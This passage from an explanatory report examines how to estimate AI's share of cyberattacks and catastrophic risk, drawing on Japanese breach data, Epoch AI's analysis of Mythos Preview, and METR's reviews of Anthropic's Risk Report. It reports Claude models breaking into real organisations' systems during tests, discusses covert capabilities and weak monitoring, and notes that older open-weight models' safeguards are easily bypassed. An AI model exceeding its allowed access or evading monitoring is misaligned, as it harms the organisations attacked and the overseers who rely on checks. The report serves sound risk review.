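| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate. At the spring rate, the Commission would have received about 90 reports in 16 days, 740 fewer than it did. AI may not account for all of those 740 reports, which made up 89% of the total, because reports were already rising before the summer. The Commission received 1,256 reports in the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day, and the spring rate was almost two-thirds higher than that.

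### Why neither figure gives AI's share

The NCSC described more attacks that used AI, but the total number of attacks may not have risen. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks in spring, 100 of them with AI, and 1,000 in autumn, 500 of them with AI. AI-assisted attacks would have risen fivefold while the total stayed the same. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports a count from the NCSC that would show whether the total rose.

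Japan's figures have the opposite problem, since they count breaches whether or not the attacker used AI. They also count reports rather than attacks. On November 13, one attack on KARTE, an online service for businesses, caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). That is more than all the reports the Commission received between April 1 and October 16. If a similar attack had produced 400 of October's 830 reports, there would have been only 431 separate attacks that month.

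The October surge included more than one attack, though. Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026) describes incidents that five organisations, including a university, a discount chain and a restaurant company, disclosed within two days. Nothing they disclosed suggested that the incidents were part of the same attack.

Changes in reporting could explain part of the rise. Japanese companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so an intrusion from August may appear in October's figures. News of large breaches may also prompt other companies to check their systems and find old intrusions. An analyst could test for this with breaches that AI hacking can't cause, such as lost laptops. If reports of lost laptops had also risen by half, the ninefold increase in unauthorised access would be about sixfold after adjusting for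 the change in reporting.

A survey can reach companies that never filed a report. AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit a third of Japan firms or their service providers* (2026) describes a Reuters poll in which a third of Japanese firms said attackers had targeted their own systems or those of an outside provider during the year. Repeating the question each year would show whether attacks were rising, regardless of how willing companies were to report them. But one attack on a large provider would count once for every customer in the survey, and the question doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

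Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. *Double Trouble* describes AI-assisted hacking only as a suspected cause of many of the breaches, and Xinhua's descriptions of the October incidents don't mention AI. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly write new software for each attack, which makes them harder to identify by their tools. Martin reports that today's AI attack tools are easy to detect, but that the NCSC expects this may change if developers of future tools prioritise stealth. The number of known AI-assisted attacks could then fall while the real number rose.

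Software makers were also issuing record numbers of fixes, many for flaws that AI had found, and each published fix can show attackers where unpatched systems are weak. Any attacks that resulted would be partly due to AI, but blocking criminals' requests to a chatbot wouldn't prevent them. A new criminal group, or one flaw in a popular program, could also cause a surge in attacks without AI.

Finally, some attackers who used AI would have succeeded without it. The share of attacks that AI caused is therefore

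*share caused by AI = share that used AI × share of those that would not have happened without it*

This leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway but did more damage because of AI. The table applies the formula to the October reports under two sets of assumptions, and the 830 is the only real figure in it.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks behind the 830 reports | 300 | 800 |
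| Share that used AI | 30% | 90% |
| Share of those that would not have happened without it | 20% | 80% |
| Attacks caused by AI | 18 | 576 |
| Share of attacks caused by AI | 6% | 72% |

An analyst who prefers the estimates in the low column needs another explanation for why reports rose so fast. The timing fits the NCSC's account, so AI probably contributed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it caused a tenth of the attacks or most of them.

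Investigators could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the incidents for signs of AI use. They could also compare well-defended companies with others, because the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. If breaches rose just as fast at well-defended companies, the attacks the NCSC described probably wouldn't explain the increase. A faster rise at poorly defended companies would fit with those attacks being the cause but wouldn't prove it, since human attackers also prefer easy targets.

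The date of the check also matters. On September 22, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in fixes. As of November 3, experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. An analyst who checked a forecast in October might have wrongly concluded that attacks had not increased.

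### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Analysts face the same problem when they try to measure how much one model adds. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. It considers the ability to find flaws in software separately from the ability to write exploits, which take advantage of known flaws.

Mythos Preview showed a clear gain in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this ability, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models roughly equal, partly because the testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum.

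The security company XBOW was less impressed than some other testers. It found the model "good, but less powerful, at validating exploits", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

The evidence on finding flaws was even more striking, but higher spending on searches could explain it. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners the model. Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for the searches. May's count was 3.62 times the baseline, so if the organisations also spent 3.62 times as much on searching, they found no more flaws per dollar than before.

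Epoch AI therefore looked at curl, a widely used program whose developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This is a fairer test of the model itself, but it covers only one program, which had been checked unusually well. The model might do much better on code that nobody has examined carefully.

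80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* estimates that Firefox's developers made about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 in February and March 2026, when they used new search software with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and then to 423 in April, when more than half came from searches with Mythos Preview. The article concludes that both the software and the new model made a large difference. Splitting the increase into stages is useful, but only a comparison at equal spending would show how much of the April jump came from the model.

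Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter. This could still save people a lot of time, because somebody has to check each false alarm. Axios reports that Palo Alto Networks initially got false alarms about 30% of the time with Mythos and other leading models.

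### Reviewing a risk with no record

A reviewer has to assess the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened by examining the developer's argument instead of its results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught. It also described the company's alignment tests and its monitoring of how staff use the models.

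Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. That reason may not hold for the next, more capable model.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the risk is low, and that an assessment would find low risk 90% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. A finding of low risk should then raise the reviewer's confidence only to 84%.

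METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out two weeks later and covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR had much more access this time. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| | Public | METR in October | METR in November |
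|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report | Redacted version | Internal version | Private version |
| Other non-public data | None | None | Extensive |
| Anthropic's control over the review | Not applicable | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |

Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led the October reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, though, so they could assess its reasoning but not check the underlying data.

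Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic reviewed it before publication. A company's veto can still bias what the public sees, because readers never learn about the reviews it blocks. The November review is easier to trust because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

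### What remains hidden after release

Waiting for more data doesn't help much in checking estimates of rare disasters. The median biosecurity expert put the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI greatly helped non-experts. The chance of going ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly help in choosing between the two estimates. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster.

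Analysts can check some earlier steps on the path to harm instead, for example by comparing forecasts with regular uplift trials or counting the dangerous requests that filters block. These checks can show that an estimate was wrong about people's abilities or intentions, but not how often someone who completed every step would cause an epidemic. The shortage of baseline data that limits cyber models is therefore even harder to fix for biological weapons.

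Developers hold much of the data on misuse privately, and they may not know what is in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

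The first count missed one case in four, and Anthropic discovered the mistake because it was preparing to share data with an outsider. Those records came from the company's own tests. Misuse by customers is harder to find, since the customers responsible have reasons to hide it and other customers have a right to privacy. An outsider who sees only a company's list of known incidents can't tell whether a short list means that misuse is rare or that the company searched poorly.

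Some evidence is unsafe to publish. A detailed account of where AI most helps people make a weapon could guide an attacker, and so could a list of unfixed software flaws. Developers can publish the flaws once they are fixed, but biological findings may stay dangerous indefinitely. In those cases, an independent reviewer can read the full version and publish a conclusion, as METR did for parts of Anthropic's report.

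Estimates also go out of date. METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed, and Anthropic had released newer ones by then. GPT-6 Astra broke into an AISI practice network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into on every attempt, so an estimate for one model may be a poor guide to the risk from its successor.

New tools can make an old model more dangerous, too. Loui told a conference in November that many criminal groups rely on older open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. They run these models inside a harness, software that guides a model through a long task. A developer that judged such a model's marginal risk to be low before these harnesses existed would have to estimate it again.

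### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a marginal-risk estimate can start with these questions:

1. What does the estimate compare the system with, and has the developer kept a fixed baseline from one report to the next?
2. What steps lead from using the system to an injury or loss, and which of them does the system make easier?
3. Does the evidence come from tests of the model, trials with people or recorded harm, and would it have looked different if the risk were high?
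4. How wide is the range, and would any value within it change the decision?
5. How much harm do the safeguards prevent once people retry or switch to another model, and has anyone outside the company checked?
6. On what date, or after what new model or tool, does the estimate expire, and what result before then would show that it was wrong?
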